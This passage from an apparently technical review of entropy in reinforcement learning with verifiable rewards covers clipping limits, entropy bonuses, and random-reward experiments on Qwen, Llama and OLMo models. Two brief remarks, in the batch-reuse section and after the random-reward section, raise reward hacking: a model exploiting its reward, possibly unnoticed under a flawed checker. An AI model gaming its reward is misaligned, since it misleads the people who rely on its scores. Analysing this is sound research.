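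Low entropy also weakens the updates that remain. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) cites an earlier theoretical result that policy entropy limits the size of the policy gradient. For example, if the model chooses between two tokens and $p$ is now the probability of the first, the expected size of the gradient on the logits, for a given advantage, is proportional to $p(1-p)$. This is about 25 times smaller at $p = 0.99$ than at $p = 0.5$. At 0.99, most samples repeat what the model already does, so rewarding them changes very little.

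Prompts the model has mastered drop out in the same way, so a plateau with few informative groups doesn't by itself indicate an exploration failure. Counting all-right and all-wrong groups separately helps, since only all-wrong groups suggest such a failure. Some of those may instead come from problems that were too hard for the model from the start.

### Early and late steps of a run

In *Decomposing the Entropy-Performance Exchange*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined the text the model generated as entropy fell. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics using GRPO with an upper clipping limit of 0.28, and divided the run into a rising stage, in which accuracy grew quickly, and a plateau stage.

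In the rising stage, entropy fell most at tokens unrelated to the task, while digits, operators and other mathematical symbols became more frequent. Fewer responses mixed languages, contained garbled or repetitive text, or failed to put exactly one answer in the required box. Much of the early fall in entropy may come from the model producing less of this bad output. A steep fall at the start of a run is therefore not by itself a reason to intervene, and Cui and colleagues recorded most of the accuracy gain in that same period.

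Deng and colleagues also found that wrong responses had higher entropy than correct ones and lost it faster. They infer that penalising mistakes plays an important part in early learning. Their measurements are compatible with the finding of Hao and colleagues that training on correct responses is what collapses entropy, because they show which responses lost entropy but not which updates caused the loss. The same parameters produce both kinds of response, so rewarding a correct solution can also make the model more certain when it writes a wrong one. The experiments that remove one kind of response from training are better evidence about the cause.

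Learning continued more slowly in the plateau stage. More than 99% of tokens changed in probability by less than 0.06 after an update, and the larger changes occurred mainly in uncertain tokens.

The same team then weighted responses by perplexity. One run favoured responses with low perplexity, meaning that the model assigned them a high probability per token, and another favoured those with high perplexity. The second run had much higher entropy but lower accuracy, and about 7% of its test responses had defects of form or language, compared with about 3% in the first. Some of the extra entropy seems to have been noise.

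### Entropy across differently trained models

Jin and colleagues (*Findings* of ACL 2026) compared models they had trained in many different ways. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems, with 16 responses to each of 256 prompts per batch. They sampled 64 answers to every problem in five mathematics benchmarks, LiveCodeBench for programming, and IF-Eval for following instructions. They repeated the main experiments with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

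Entropy correlated strongly with the variety of wording. The team measured the share of distinct word sequences, from one to five tokens long, in answers to AIME problems. Across four runs with different entropy bonuses, one of them negative, the average Spearman correlation between this share and entropy was 0.88. The correlation for Llama was 0.89. These correlations don't show that the model had more ways to solve a problem at higher entropy, because two solutions can use the same method and still differ in most of their phrases.

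Entropy collapse also coincided with overconfidence. Before training, Qwen gave correct responses a higher average probability per token than wrong ones. GRPO raised both probabilities and narrowed the gap between them. A negative entropy bonus strengthened this effect and a positive one weakened it. Jin and colleagues call the change miscalibration, though they measured how well the model's probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones. The narrower gap would also weaken the covariance that pushes entropy down, which may be one reason entropy falls more slowly later in a run.

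Accuracy had no such regular relation to entropy. Jin and colleagues computed these Spearman correlations between entropy and benchmark scores:

| Benchmark | Qwen mean@64 | Qwen pass@64 | Llama mean@64 | Llama pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 0.42 | 0.13 | −0.09 | 0.39 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.05 | 0.25 | −0.35 | −0.46 |
| MATH500 | 0.09 | 0.46 | −0.03 | −0.31 |
| AMC 2023 | −0.13 | 0.59 | 0.03 | −0.26 |
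| Minerva | −0.15 | 0.57 | −0.49 | −0.12 |
| LiveCodeBench | −0.89 | −0.19 | −0.54 | −0.89 |
| IF-Eval | 0.63 | −0.32 | −0.83 | 0.46 |

If the law of Cui and colleagues held across training recipes, the correlations in the mean@64 columns would all be strongly negative. For Qwen, only the LiveCodeBench correlation is. The law could still hold within a single run without intervention, because the correlations compare finished models. The MATH500 figure of 0.09, for example, is calculated from the scores and final entropies of 29 trained Qwen models in the paper. But the correlations do support the objection that the law need not hold under intervention. So does a run in which an adaptive entropy bonus kept entropy near its starting value and accuracy on AIME 2024 still rose, ending above that of plain GRPO.

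For Qwen, higher entropy correlated with higher pass@64 on three of the mathematics benchmarks, as one would expect if entropy preserves alternative solutions. For Llama, the correlations were negative on all three. But the Llama correlations come from only six models, and with a sample that small, a Spearman correlation needs an absolute value of about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level. Another weakness is that the scores come from the checkpoint that did best on a validation benchmark, while the entropies come from the end of training.

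### Clipping, reuse of batches and variety of data

Jin and colleagues also varied the settings one at a time and found that the clipping limits, the number of updates per batch, and the diversity of the training problems affect entropy. The scores below are Qwen's averages over the five mathematics benchmarks. The clipping runs used four updates per batch, and the runs on 616 problems used one.

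| Training run | Final entropy (nats) | mean@64 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1 | 74.4 |
| Two updates per batch | 0.023 | 44.8 | 73.2 |
| Four updates per batch | 0.018 | 45.0 | 71.3 |
| Upper clipping limit 0.28 | 0.539 | 44.0 | 73.8 |
| Lower clipping limit 0.28 | 0.016 | 43.9 | 67.8 |
| Lower clipping limit 0.12 | 0.047 | 42.2 | 69.4 |
| No clipping | 0.067 | 45.0 | 72.0 |
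| 616 similar problems | 0.024 | 45.1 | 69.6 |
| 616 random problems | 0.029 | 41.2 | 71.8 |

Raising the upper clipping limit let rare tokens in correct responses gain more probability, and entropy rose instead of collapsing. Widening the lower limit to 0.28 let rare tokens in wrong responses lose more probability, and entropy fell slightly further than under the default. The first run ended with more than 30 times the entropy of the second. Its pass@64 was six points higher, but mean@64 was practically the same in both runs.

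Taking more updates from the same batch made entropy fall faster with the default limits and rise faster with the higher upper limit. It also raised the training reward, but Qwen's mean@64 gained less than a point and its pass@64 fell by three points. With Llama the training reward rose too, while mean@64 in mathematics dropped from 26.0 with one update to 22.3 with two and 21.4 with four. Jin and colleagues suggest that the cause is overfitting. Reward rose and held-out accuracy fell here in ordinary mathematics training because the software reused each batch more often, though an engineer who saw that pattern might well suspect that the model was exploiting the reward.

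To vary the diversity of the data, the team grouped the problems by similarity and built training sets of decreasing size from the largest groups, along with random sets of the same sizes. Smaller sets generally led to lower entropy. Similarity itself had a modest effect, which reversed at one of the five sizes. Smaller sets also repeat more often, with a set of 616 problems repeating every two or three batches, so the low entropy of the smallest sets may be due more to repetition than to lack of variety.

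Jin and colleagues stress that the model trained on 616 similar problems matched the one trained on all 17,000. It did on mean@64, but its pass@64 was almost five points lower. The model trained on 616 random problems scored four points lower on mean@64 than the one trained on similar problems. With one score per setting and no error range, it is hard to know how much of this is chance, and differences of under a point in the table probably mean little.

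### Tokens with positive advantages and the reweighting remedy

Like Hao and colleagues, Jin and colleagues separated the effects of reward and penalty. Qwen's entropy ended at 0.015 nats when they updated the model only on tokens with zero or positive advantages, and at 0.884 when they used only tokens with zero or negative advantages. For Llama the values were 0.028 and 2.180. They conclude that tokens with positive advantages are the main cause of collapse. Both restricted runs scored lower in mean@64 than ordinary GRPO with four updates.

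They give the same explanation as the covariance account. But when they recorded the covariance and the entropy change at each step, the two correlated only weakly in all five settings they tried. They suspect the optimiser weakens the correlation, because the derivation assumes plain gradient steps and training uses AdamW, a variant of Adam.

The remedy they propose, Positive-Advantage Reweighting, multiplies the loss on tokens with positive advantages by a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. One version sets $\lambda$ to zero for the first half of training and then raises it steadily to 1, and another raises it from epoch to epoch. The third version adjusts $\lambda$ to the current entropy:

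$$\lambda_{k+1}=\begin{cases}\mathrm{clip}(\lambda_k-0.05,\,0,\,1) & \text{if } \mathcal H_k<0.2\\ \mathrm{clip}(\lambda_k+0.05,\,0,\,1) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $k$ is the training step. If entropy drops below 0.2 nats, rewarded tokens count for less and entropy recovers. If it rises above the target, they count for more. The rule works as intended, and entropy stayed near 0.2 in both models.

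This third version improved accuracy only slightly. With it, Qwen reached a mean@64 of 45.7 in mathematics, the highest of all the entropy-control methods in the study, compared with 45.0 for GRPO with the same four updates per batch. Its pass@64 was 73.2, compared with 71.3 for GRPO. The next-best method, which adds an entropy term to the advantage, reached a mean@64 of 45.5 even though its entropy ended at only 0.017 nats, less than a tenth of the third version's. A control that ignored a small random selection of the tokens with positive advantages scored 44.9.

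On Llama, the remedy raised mean@64 from 21.4 to 21.6. GRPO with one update per batch and no entropy control scored 26.0.

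## Experiments on clipping, with real and random rewards

When Jin and colleagues raised the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28, entropy rose instead of collapsing. The *DAPO* team had introduced this technique in March 2025 under the name clip-higher, after entropy collapsed in their own early runs.

### The origin of clip-higher

The argument for clip-higher is about how much one batch of text can raise a token's probability. With a limit of 0.2, a rewarded token that had a probability of 0.01 when the model wrote it gets no further upward push beyond a cutoff of 0.012. For a token at 0.9, the cutoff is 1.08, which no probability can reach, so clipping doesn't restrict its rise. The same is true of any token above 0.833. A good but unlikely token therefore gains probability slowly even if every batch rewards it. If each batch took it exactly to the cutoff, it would need 22 batches to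 get from 0.01 to 0.5, or 16 with a limit of 0.28.

*DAPO* found that the tokens clipped at the upper limit had probabilities below 0.2 on average. It raised the upper limit to 0.28 but kept the lower one at 0.2, because widening the lower limit would let training reduce the probabilities of unlikely tokens to zero.

They then compared entropy and AIME 2024 accuracy before and after raising the upper limit. Entropy no longer collapsed, which is decent evidence that the limit affects entropy. In a run of Qwen2.5-32B that already ignored truncated responses, the AIME score rose from 36 to 38. The complete system, with three further changes, reached 50. The two-point gain is weak evidence that raising the limit improves accuracy, because it equals 0.6 of a problem on a 30-problem test and the team gave no error range.

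The names are easy to confuse. Clip-high is what happens when a rewarded token reaches the upper limit, and clip-higher is a setting that makes this happen less often, so the two have opposite effects on entropy. The lower limit causes similar trouble, because $\varepsilon_{\text{low}}$ is a distance from 1, and a smaller value makes clip-low act sooner. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out the direction of each effect:

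| Change from the usual 0.2 | What happens to clipping | Effect on entropy |
|---|---|---|
| larger $\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$ (clip-higher) | less clip-high | up |
| smaller $\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$ | more clip-high | down |
| larger $\varepsilon_{\text{low}}$ | less clip-low | down |
| smaller $\varepsilon_{\text{low}}$ | more clip-low | up |

### How clipping moves entropy

A coin-flip reward shows the effect of clipping clearly. Suppose the model chooses between a common token with probability 0.95 and a rare one with probability 0.05, which gives an entropy of 0.199 nats, and it samples the rare one. A coin flip decides whether training rewards or penalises that token. Without clipping, the updates would raise or lower its logit by 0.3 relative to the other token's. Both clipping limits are 0.2, and for simplicity we assume that a clipped token stops exactly at its limit, so the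 rare token's probability rises to 0.06 or falls to 0.04.

| Clipping | Probability after a reward | Probability after a penalty | Average entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.066 | 0.038 | 0.202 |
| clip-high only | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.193 |
| clip-low only | 0.066 | 0.040 | 0.206 |
| both | 0.060 | 0.040 | 0.197 |

Clip-high removes part of the rare token's gains, and clip-low removes part of its losses. With both on, entropy falls slightly because a token reaches the upper limit sooner. On a logarithmic scale, the upper limit of 1.2 is 0.18 above 1, while the lower limit of 0.8 is 0.22 below it. If the model had written the common token, the same change in logits would have moved its probability by less than 2%, too little to reach either limit.

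Park and colleagues turned this into a general formula. If a penalised token has passed the lower limit, clipping sets its push to zero, which is the same as leaving the push in place and adding an equal one in the opposite direction. The same goes for a rewarded token past the upper limit. The entropy change therefore splits into an unclipped part and two corrections. Write $s_a=-\log p_a-H$ for how much more surprising token $a$ is than the average token at its position. Under natural policy gradient,

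$$\Delta H\approx c\,\Big(\mathbb E[A\,s]+\mathbb E\big[\max(-A,0)\,s\,\mathbf 1_X\big]-\mathbb E\big[\max(A,0)\,s\,\mathbf 1_Y\big]\Big)$$

where $A$ is the advantage, $c$ is the learning rate times how often the model visits the position, and the averages run over tokens drawn from the current model. $\mathbf 1_X$ is 1 for tokens below the lower limit and 0 for the rest, and $\mathbf 1_Y$ does the same for tokens above the upper limit. The first term equals $-\mathrm{Cov}(\log p_a, A)$, so it is the covariance account again. The middle term is the effect of clip-low and the last is the effect of clip-high.

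The direction of each correction in the formula depends on which tokens are clipped. Clip-low raises entropy and clip-high lowers it if the clipped tokens have positive $s$, meaning that they are rare (less likely than $e^{-H}$). If training mostly clipped common tokens, both effects would reverse.

To rule this out, Park and colleagues assume a "heavy head", where one token holds nearly all the probability at each position. The head token is then too likely to hit either limit after a small step, and every other token falls on the rare side of the line. They measured how often real models meet this condition, including on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems:

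| Model and problems | Top token at least 0.7 | At least 0.9 | At least 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, GSM8K, before training | 88% | 78% | 63% |
| the same after 360 steps | 97% | 92% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, AIME 2024 | 94% | 86% | 79% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct, AIME 2024 | 86% | 76% | 64% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct, GSM8K | 80% | 66% | 50% |

The last column matters for the proof because, for a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, the theorem requires the top token to have a probability of about 0.987 or more, even for very small steps. Between half and six-sevenths of positions in the table come close to that, but they have almost no entropy to lose. The theorem doesn't cover the forks, which hold most of a response's entropy and are where RLVR changes entropy most. Because the requirement is for the worst case, the conclusion may well hold at many forks too, but the proof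 doesn't establish this. The proof also covers only a single step from a single sample.

As a further check on the role of the heavy head, Park and colleagues used random rewards to train a randomly initialized 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, whose next-token distribution is close to uniform. Entropy changed by about 0.00005 nats over 30 epochs. This agrees with the theory but is a weak test, because a uniform distribution has the highest possible entropy, and any small update near that maximum would barely change the entropy.

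### One update in four versions

A better test uses a real model, real rewards and the AdamW optimiser. Park and colleagues took checkpoints of Qwen2.5-3B from three training configurations (ordinary clipping, no clip-high and no clip-low) at steps 120, 240 and 360, with two stored batches for each checkpoint. The resulting 18 cases contain nearly 400,000 response tokens.

In each case they made one update, during which clipping can't have any effect because every importance ratio is still 1. They then copied everything that could influence the next update, including the parameters, the optimiser's running averages, the data order and the random number generator's state. From this copy they made the second update four times: without clipping, with clip-low only, with clip-high only, and with both. They measured the entropy of the four resulting models on the same text.

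| Average effect on entropy, in thousandths of a nat | Other kind of clipping off | Other kind on |
|---|---|---|
| turning on clip-low | +0.54 | +0.64 |
| turning on clip-high | −1.57 | −1.48 |

Both effects have the predicted sign, and neither depends much on the other. Together they lower entropy by only 0.00094 nats in one update, but at that rate 100 clipped updates would lower it by 0.09 nats, which is more than the entropy remaining at the end of most of Jin and colleagues' runs.

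The four versions differ only in clipping, so this is about as clear a demonstration as the subject offers that clipping causes the differences in entropy. It also removes a doubt about the theory, which treats the model as a lookup table and ignores the optimiser. Because the test measures all four versions on the same text, it can't show whether clipping also affects entropy by changing which positions the model reaches. It also covers only single updates of one small model, and Park and colleagues report only averages over the 18 cases.

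*Exploration vs Exploitation*, by Peter Chen and colleagues, reports that clipping usually affects under 1% of tokens in GRPO, and never affected more than 0.2% in their runs of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Measurements by Cui and colleagues make it less surprising that so few tokens can matter, since 0.2% of tokens contributed twice the net covariance.

### Entropy under a coin-flip reward

Random rewards are useful for studying clipping because they make the advantage independent of what the model wrote. The covariance is therefore zero, so to first order, any steady drift in entropy must come from clipping.

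Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K problems with a reward of 1 or 0 decided by a coin flip, using three random seeds. Entropy fell with both clipping limits at 0.2 and rose without clip-high. Tightening or loosening either limit changed entropy as the theory predicts, and adding a small penalty for drift from a reference model didn't change the pattern.

Entropy also fell under equal clipping limits in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and in OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, an openly documented model from the Allen Institute for AI. For OLMo, the team tightened both limits to 0.1 because the effect was slow to appear. Entropy in the Qwen model also fell when the coin was biased to 30% or 70%, and when the rewards came from a normal distribution. All these models have only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters.

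Chen and colleagues ran a similar experiment on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a larger model specialised for mathematics. Entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it. The first-order theory does not explain the rise, because it predicts no change in entropy when rewards are random and nothing is clipped.

They found it in the second-order term. For a choice between two tokens, a random update lowers entropy on average if the more likely token has a probability below 0.824, and raises it if the probability is higher. In the unclipped row of the coin-flip table, for example, entropy rises from 0.199 to 0.202 nats. At most positions in a language model's text, one token is much more likely than the others, so noise alone can make entropy drift upwards. Random rewards therefore isolate clipping slightly less well than the first-order formula suggests, though the matched updates don't have this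 problem.

### Benchmark scores under rewards that carry no information

Training with random rewards attracted attention because it sometimes improves test scores. In *Spurious Rewards*, Rulin Shao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using GRPO with randomly assigned rewards. The model's accuracy on MATH500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct. If the effects add up, only 7.7 of those 29.1 points came from the rewards being correct.

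Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, which they say amplifies behaviour that was already likely after pretraining, such as reasoning by writing Python code without running it. According to a summary of *Spurious Rewards*, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did this on 65% of problems before training and on over 90% afterwards, whatever the quality of the reward, and its accuracy rose with its use of code. Llama and OLMo models either wrote no code or did worse when they wrote it, and spurious rewards that encouraged code lowered their accuracy.

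A rival explanation is that MATH500 problems were in the pretraining data and training brought back memorised answers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) trained Qwen models with random rewards, inverted rewards (given only for wrong answers), and rewards for matching a common wrong answer, and attributes the gains to this contamination. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for the layers where the recall happens. It counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, but this would also be true of a question the model had learned to solve.

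Chen and colleagues dispute both explanations. In their repeated runs of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, scores often improved without clipping and could decline with it, which makes it hard to attribute the gain to clipping. They also calculate that the unclipped part of the training signal is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This is weaker evidence than the runs because it compares sizes and ignores direction. Under random rewards, the unclipped part changes direction between updates and largely cancels out, while a bias from clipping can accumulate. At a ratio of 17, a steady bias would match the accumulated noise from the unclipped part after about 300 updates.

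As evidence against contamination, Chen and colleagues cite R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. It gained from random rewards too. Without clipping, its score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, then dropped sharply when the gradients exploded around step 150. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, whose training data may also have included the test, didn't gain comparably. But they also report that the Llama model's base and teacher models both show contamination on MATH500, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of contamination.

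Their own proposal is that strong models benefit because random rewards do them less harm. Suppose $n$ of the $G$ responses in a group are correct. They define damage as the advantage that accurate rewards would have given the correct responses, minus what the random ones gave, leaving out the division by the standard deviation. The average damage is

$$\frac{n(G-n)}{G}$$

For groups of 16, the formula gives 4 when half the responses are correct and 0.94 when either 15 or only one is correct. More importantly, its result equals the total that accurate rewards would have given the correct responses, so with random rewards those responses receive nothing on average. The formula can help explain why strong models had smoother training curves, but not why their scores went up.

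The gain from random rewards may be smaller than the headline result suggests. Chen and colleagues cite Oertell and colleagues, who found that random rewards did not reliably improve reasoning and sometimes made it worse. Oertell and colleagues attribute the reported gains partly to how researchers evaluated the models. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on harder problems, from past AIME contests, its score fluctuated without improving much.

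### Entropy as the whole objective

Park and colleagues suggest that random rewards work mainly by lowering entropy, which changes how the model reasons. Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) lowered entropy directly in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*. Their only reward was negative entropy, which is higher when the model is more certain and requires no answer key. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, they report results as good as or better than those of GRPO and a related algorithm, RLOO, both trained on 60,000 labelled examples.

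Contamination can't easily explain every result of this kind. *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning* describes a 7-billion-parameter model pretrained from scratch on data with test problems removed. The paper reports substantial gains in mathematics, logic and programming after about ten gradient steps on a single unlabelled example. Ten steps are too few to teach much mathematics, so it is more likely that the model could already solve the problems and became more consistent.

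This works if the model's most likely answer is usually right. Suppose a model gives one right and one wrong answer to each of two problems, and is right 60% of the time on the first and 40% on the second. If training makes it always give its most likely answer, accuracy rises to 100% on the first problem and falls to 0% on the second. Mean accuracy stays at 50%, but the model can no longer solve the second problem. With 80 problems of the first kind and 20 of the second, mean accuracy would instead rise from 56% to 80%, even though training provided no correct answers. Chen and colleagues warn that a weak model can settle on wrong answers when trained on hard problems.

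But lower entropy isn't necessary for such gains. Tianle Wang's *Entropy Maximization Alone Can Improve LLM Reasoning Performance* examines an earlier result in which a loss that only raised entropy, with no reward for correct answers, improved Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B by 27.4% on MATH500. Chen and colleagues' unclipped runs also improved while entropy rose. Lower entropy isn't sufficient either. Random rewards lowered it in Qwen, Llama and OLMo models, but Shao and colleagues saw clear gains mainly in Qwen.

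An engineer who sees entropy fall and a benchmark score rise therefore can't conclude that the reward has taught the model anything, because clipping with random rewards can produce both. A run with random rewards and otherwise identical settings is the obvious control, and it seems indispensable for Qwen models on mathematics. The random-reward runs also suggest that reward hacking could go unnoticed. A seriously flawed checker could still appear to work, because the held-out score might have risen under almost any reward.

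### Clipping with real rewards

Real rewards bring back the covariance term, which usually lowers entropy. When Park and colleagues turned clip-high off and kept clip-low on, entropy rose with random rewards but fell with real ones, though less than with ordinary clipping. They attribute the fall to the suppression of wrong reasoning paths. This explanation fits poorly with the experiments in which Hao and colleagues and Jin and colleagues traced entropy collapse to rewarded responses rather than penalised ones.

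Park and colleagues then tested whether the entropy that clipping preserves is useful. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the math problems published with *DAPO*, switched off each kind of clipping in turn, and ran each configuration three times. Each score is an average over four math benchmarks and three late checkpoints, and is followed by the standard deviation across the three runs.

| Clipping | pass@32 | mean@32 |
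|---|---|---|
| both limits at 0.2 | 53.5 ± 2.7 | 38.0 ± 1.0 |
| no clip-high | 58.5 ± 2.6 | 38.2 ± 3.1 |
| no clip-low | 50.2 ± 4.7 | 35.6 ± 1.8 |

Without clip-high, the model solved more problems at least once in 32 attempts, but its average accuracy did not improve. Jin and colleagues found a similar result when they raised the upper limit to 0.28. The five-point gain in pass@32 is a little over twice its standard error, which is not significant at the 5% level with three runs per condition. The three-point loss without clip-low is about as large as its standard error and could easily be due to chance.

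The average also combines very different results across benchmarks. On AIME 2024, removing clip-high raised pass@32 from 26.3 to 38.2, a gain much larger than the spread between runs. On MATH500, it fell from 88.3 to 85.7, and the standard deviation grew from 1.2 to 11.3. At least one of the three runs must have done much worse than the others, so removing the upper limit altogether may make training less stable.

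Park and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on GSM8K with 15 combinations of clipping limits, using 0.2, 0.25 and 0.3 for the upper limit and five values from 0.1 to 0.3 for the lower limit. Across these combinations, entropy was strongly associated with pass@32 by all four measures of correlation they tried, but it had no clear monotonic relation to mean@32. Changing the limits changed entropy fairly smoothly, except that entropy exploded whenever the lower limit was 0.1.

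Losing rare correct answers can produce this pattern. Suppose a model nearly always gives the same wrong answer to a problem but has a 2% chance of answering correctly on each attempt. It solves the problem at least once in 32 attempts with probability $1-0.98^{32}$, or 48%. If training removes that 2% chance, pass@32 on the problem drops by 48 percentage points and mean@32 by only 2. High pass@32 can therefore come from occasional lucky answers, and it need not mean that the model has several sound methods. These rare correct answers are still useful in training, because about 15% of groups of eight responses would contain at least one to reinforce.

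The evidence supports loosening the upper clipping limit to preserve variety in a model's answers, but it doesn't show that entropy predicts pass@k in general. Park and colleagues varied only the clipping limits of one model and tested it on the kind of problem it had trained on. Jin and colleagues compared more varied training recipes and found that the link between entropy and pass@k was at most moderate in Qwen and mostly reversed in their few Llama models. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, however, Park and colleagues found that settings with higher entropy also raised pass@8 while leaving mean@8 about the same.

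### Which models benefit from clip-higher

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, found that the benefit of a higher upper clipping limit depends on the starting model. They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, using both base versions and "aligned" versions that had already had further training. The higher limit slowed the fall in entropy and improved accuracy in the aligned models, but it barely changed entropy in the base models and sometimes lowered their accuracy.

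They explain the difference partly by how often clipping occurs. In the base models it affected only about 0.3% of tokens, so raising the limit could change little. But clipping was at least as rare in Chen and colleagues' runs, where it determined whether entropy rose or fell, so a low rate can't fully explain the difference. The *DAPO* team also found that raising the limit markedly affected entropy in a base model, the much larger Qwen2.5-32B. Reuse of samples may account for some of the disagreement, because the *DAPO* runs made 16 updates per batch, which gives probabilities more opportunity to drift to a limit.

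The best upper limit also differed by model size. Liu and colleagues tried values from 0.2 to 0.32 on the aligned models. The 4-billion-parameter model kept improving up to 0.32, while the 8-billion-parameter model did best at 0.28. They describe the trend in the smaller model as a kind of scaling law, but a handful of settings on one model is weak evidence for that. It is safer to conclude that 0.28, which many researchers have copied from *DAPO*, is a reasonable place to start a search.

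They also found that an upper limit of 0.2 most often clipped connectives such as "therefore", "if" and "but", which tend to open a new step in an argument. At 0.28, clipping became rarer and shifted to words such as "is" and "the". The connectives resemble the high-entropy forks that Wang, Yu and colleagues identified, so the usual limit of 0.2 seems to most restrict the words a model uses to change direction.

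## Experiments on entropy bonuses and other entropy controls

Clipping limits change entropy indirectly, by deciding which updates take full effect. An entropy bonus acts directly, by paying the model for being uncertain. With $J(\theta)$ the clipped objective and $\mathcal H(\theta)$ the average token entropy of the batch, a bonus of weight $\lambda$ changes the objective to

$$J(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathcal H(\theta)$$

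Entropy bonuses have long been used in reinforcement learning, but they have had mixed results with language models, largely because their weight is hard to set.

### Why a fixed weight is hard to set

In the covariance account, with natural gradients, the reward and the bonus cancel at a given position when

$$\lambda=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\log p_a,\,A_a)}{\mathrm{Var}(\log p_a)}$$

For three tokens with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 that lead to a correct answer 60%, 40% and 30% of the time, this weight is 0.156. If training moves the probabilities to 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03 without changing the success rates, the weight falls to 0.083. Where the choice of token doesn't affect the reward, the covariance is zero and any bonus raises entropy. A fixed bonus uses the same weight at all these positions and at every stage of training.

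The size of the vocabulary makes matters worse. Suppose again that one token out of 100,000 raises the chance of success and all the others are equally bad. Training with a fixed bonus eventually gives the good token these probabilities:

| Weight $\lambda$ | Token adds 0.05 to the chance of success | Token adds 0.025 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.003 | 99.4% | 4.0% |
| 0.005 | 18% | 0.15% |
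| 0.01 | 0.15% | 0.01% |

Real runs stop long before they settle, but the table shows that only a narrow range of weights separates a bonus that does almost nothing from one that overwhelms the reward. The right weight also depends on the problems, since 0.003 is harmless in one column and ruinous in the other.

The entropy bonus also gains weight relative to the policy gradient as the model learns and groups whose responses all earn the same reward become more common. These groups contribute no policy gradient, but the bonus still acts on their tokens. For this reason, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) remove them from the batch in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*.

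### Conflicting results with plain bonuses

Cui and colleagues tried four fixed weights for the entropy bonus. At 0.0001 and 0.001, the bonus hardly affected entropy, and at 0.01 entropy exploded. A weight of 0.005 kept entropy stable, but accuracy was no better than that of the other baselines. They describe naive entropy regularization as proven ineffective, but four weights are too few to prove that, especially as only one of them stabilized entropy.

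He and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about accuracy. In preliminary runs for Skywork-OR1, a family of reasoning models that starts from models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a weight of 0.005 prevented collapse better than 0.001 and gave higher test scores. Both teams found that a weight of about 0.005 can hold entropy up. One possible reason they disagree about accuracy is that Cui and colleagues started from base models, while He and colleagues started from distilled models that already wrote long chains of reasoning.

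There is more agreement about the KL penalty, which limits drift from a fixed reference model. At a single position, training with a penalty of weight $\beta$ converges to token probabilities $p_a$ proportional to $p^{\text{ref}}_a e^{r_a/\beta}$, where $p^{\text{ref}}_a$ is the reference model's probability for the token and $r_a$ is its expected reward. This avoids the main fault of the entropy bonus, because a token that is very unlikely under the reference model stays improbable. But the penalty also resists every useful change. Cui and colleagues found that it stabilised entropy but lowered accuracy. In an experiment by He and colleagues, a 7-billion-parameter model was trained with $\beta=0.001$, and training then continued either with or without the penalty. With the penalty, the model moved back towards the reference until the two were nearly the same, and its score on AIME 2024 improved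 only a little further.

### Adjusting the weight during training

He and colleagues found that a good weight is often hard to choose in advance, so they let the software adjust it. At step $k$, with entropy $\mathcal H_k$ and a target of 0.2 nats, the weight $\alpha_k$ of the bonus follows

$$\alpha_k=\begin{cases}c_k & \text{if } \mathcal H_k\le 0.2\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad c_{k+1}=\begin{cases}c_k+0.005 & \text{if } \mathcal H_k<0.2\\ c_k-0.005 & \text{if } \mathcal H_k>0.2\end{cases}$$

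with $c_0=0$ and $\alpha_k$ never negative. The step size is coarse, since a single step equals the whole weight that stabilised entropy for Cui and colleagues, and two steps equal the weight that made it explode. The rule can afford this because the bonus switches off as soon as entropy exceeds the target. It can only push entropy up, so it protects against collapse but does nothing about an explosion with another cause.

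Under this rule, the entropy of Skywork-OR1-Math-7B generally stayed at or above 0.2 nats in all stages of training, while its AIME 2024 score rose steadily to 69.8%. This was a single run with no matched run without the rule for comparison, so it shows only that the rule can keep entropy up while the model continues to learn. Accuracy also rose without an entropy collapse in Jin and colleagues' run with an adaptive bonus.

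Another run by He and colleagues suggests that an entropy bonus may be unnecessary if each batch of samples is used for only one update. Their experimental baseline was trained this way, with neither an entropy bonus nor a KL penalty. After 2,700 steps it scored 69.2% on AIME 2024, 53.3% on AIME 2025 and 50.5% on LiveCodeBench, an average of 57.7%. Their released 7-billion-parameter model, trained with the full recipe including entropy control, averaged 57.5%. They also found that extra updates per batch made entropy collapse faster, and that neither the adaptive bonus nor clip-higher fully made up for this. Enlarging the batch or the group had little effect. Jin and colleagues similarly found that Llama did better with one update per batch than with four updates and their entropy control. Reusing samples less therefore seems worth trying before any of the controls below, though it requires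 generating more text for the same number of updates.

### Clip-Cov and KL-Cov

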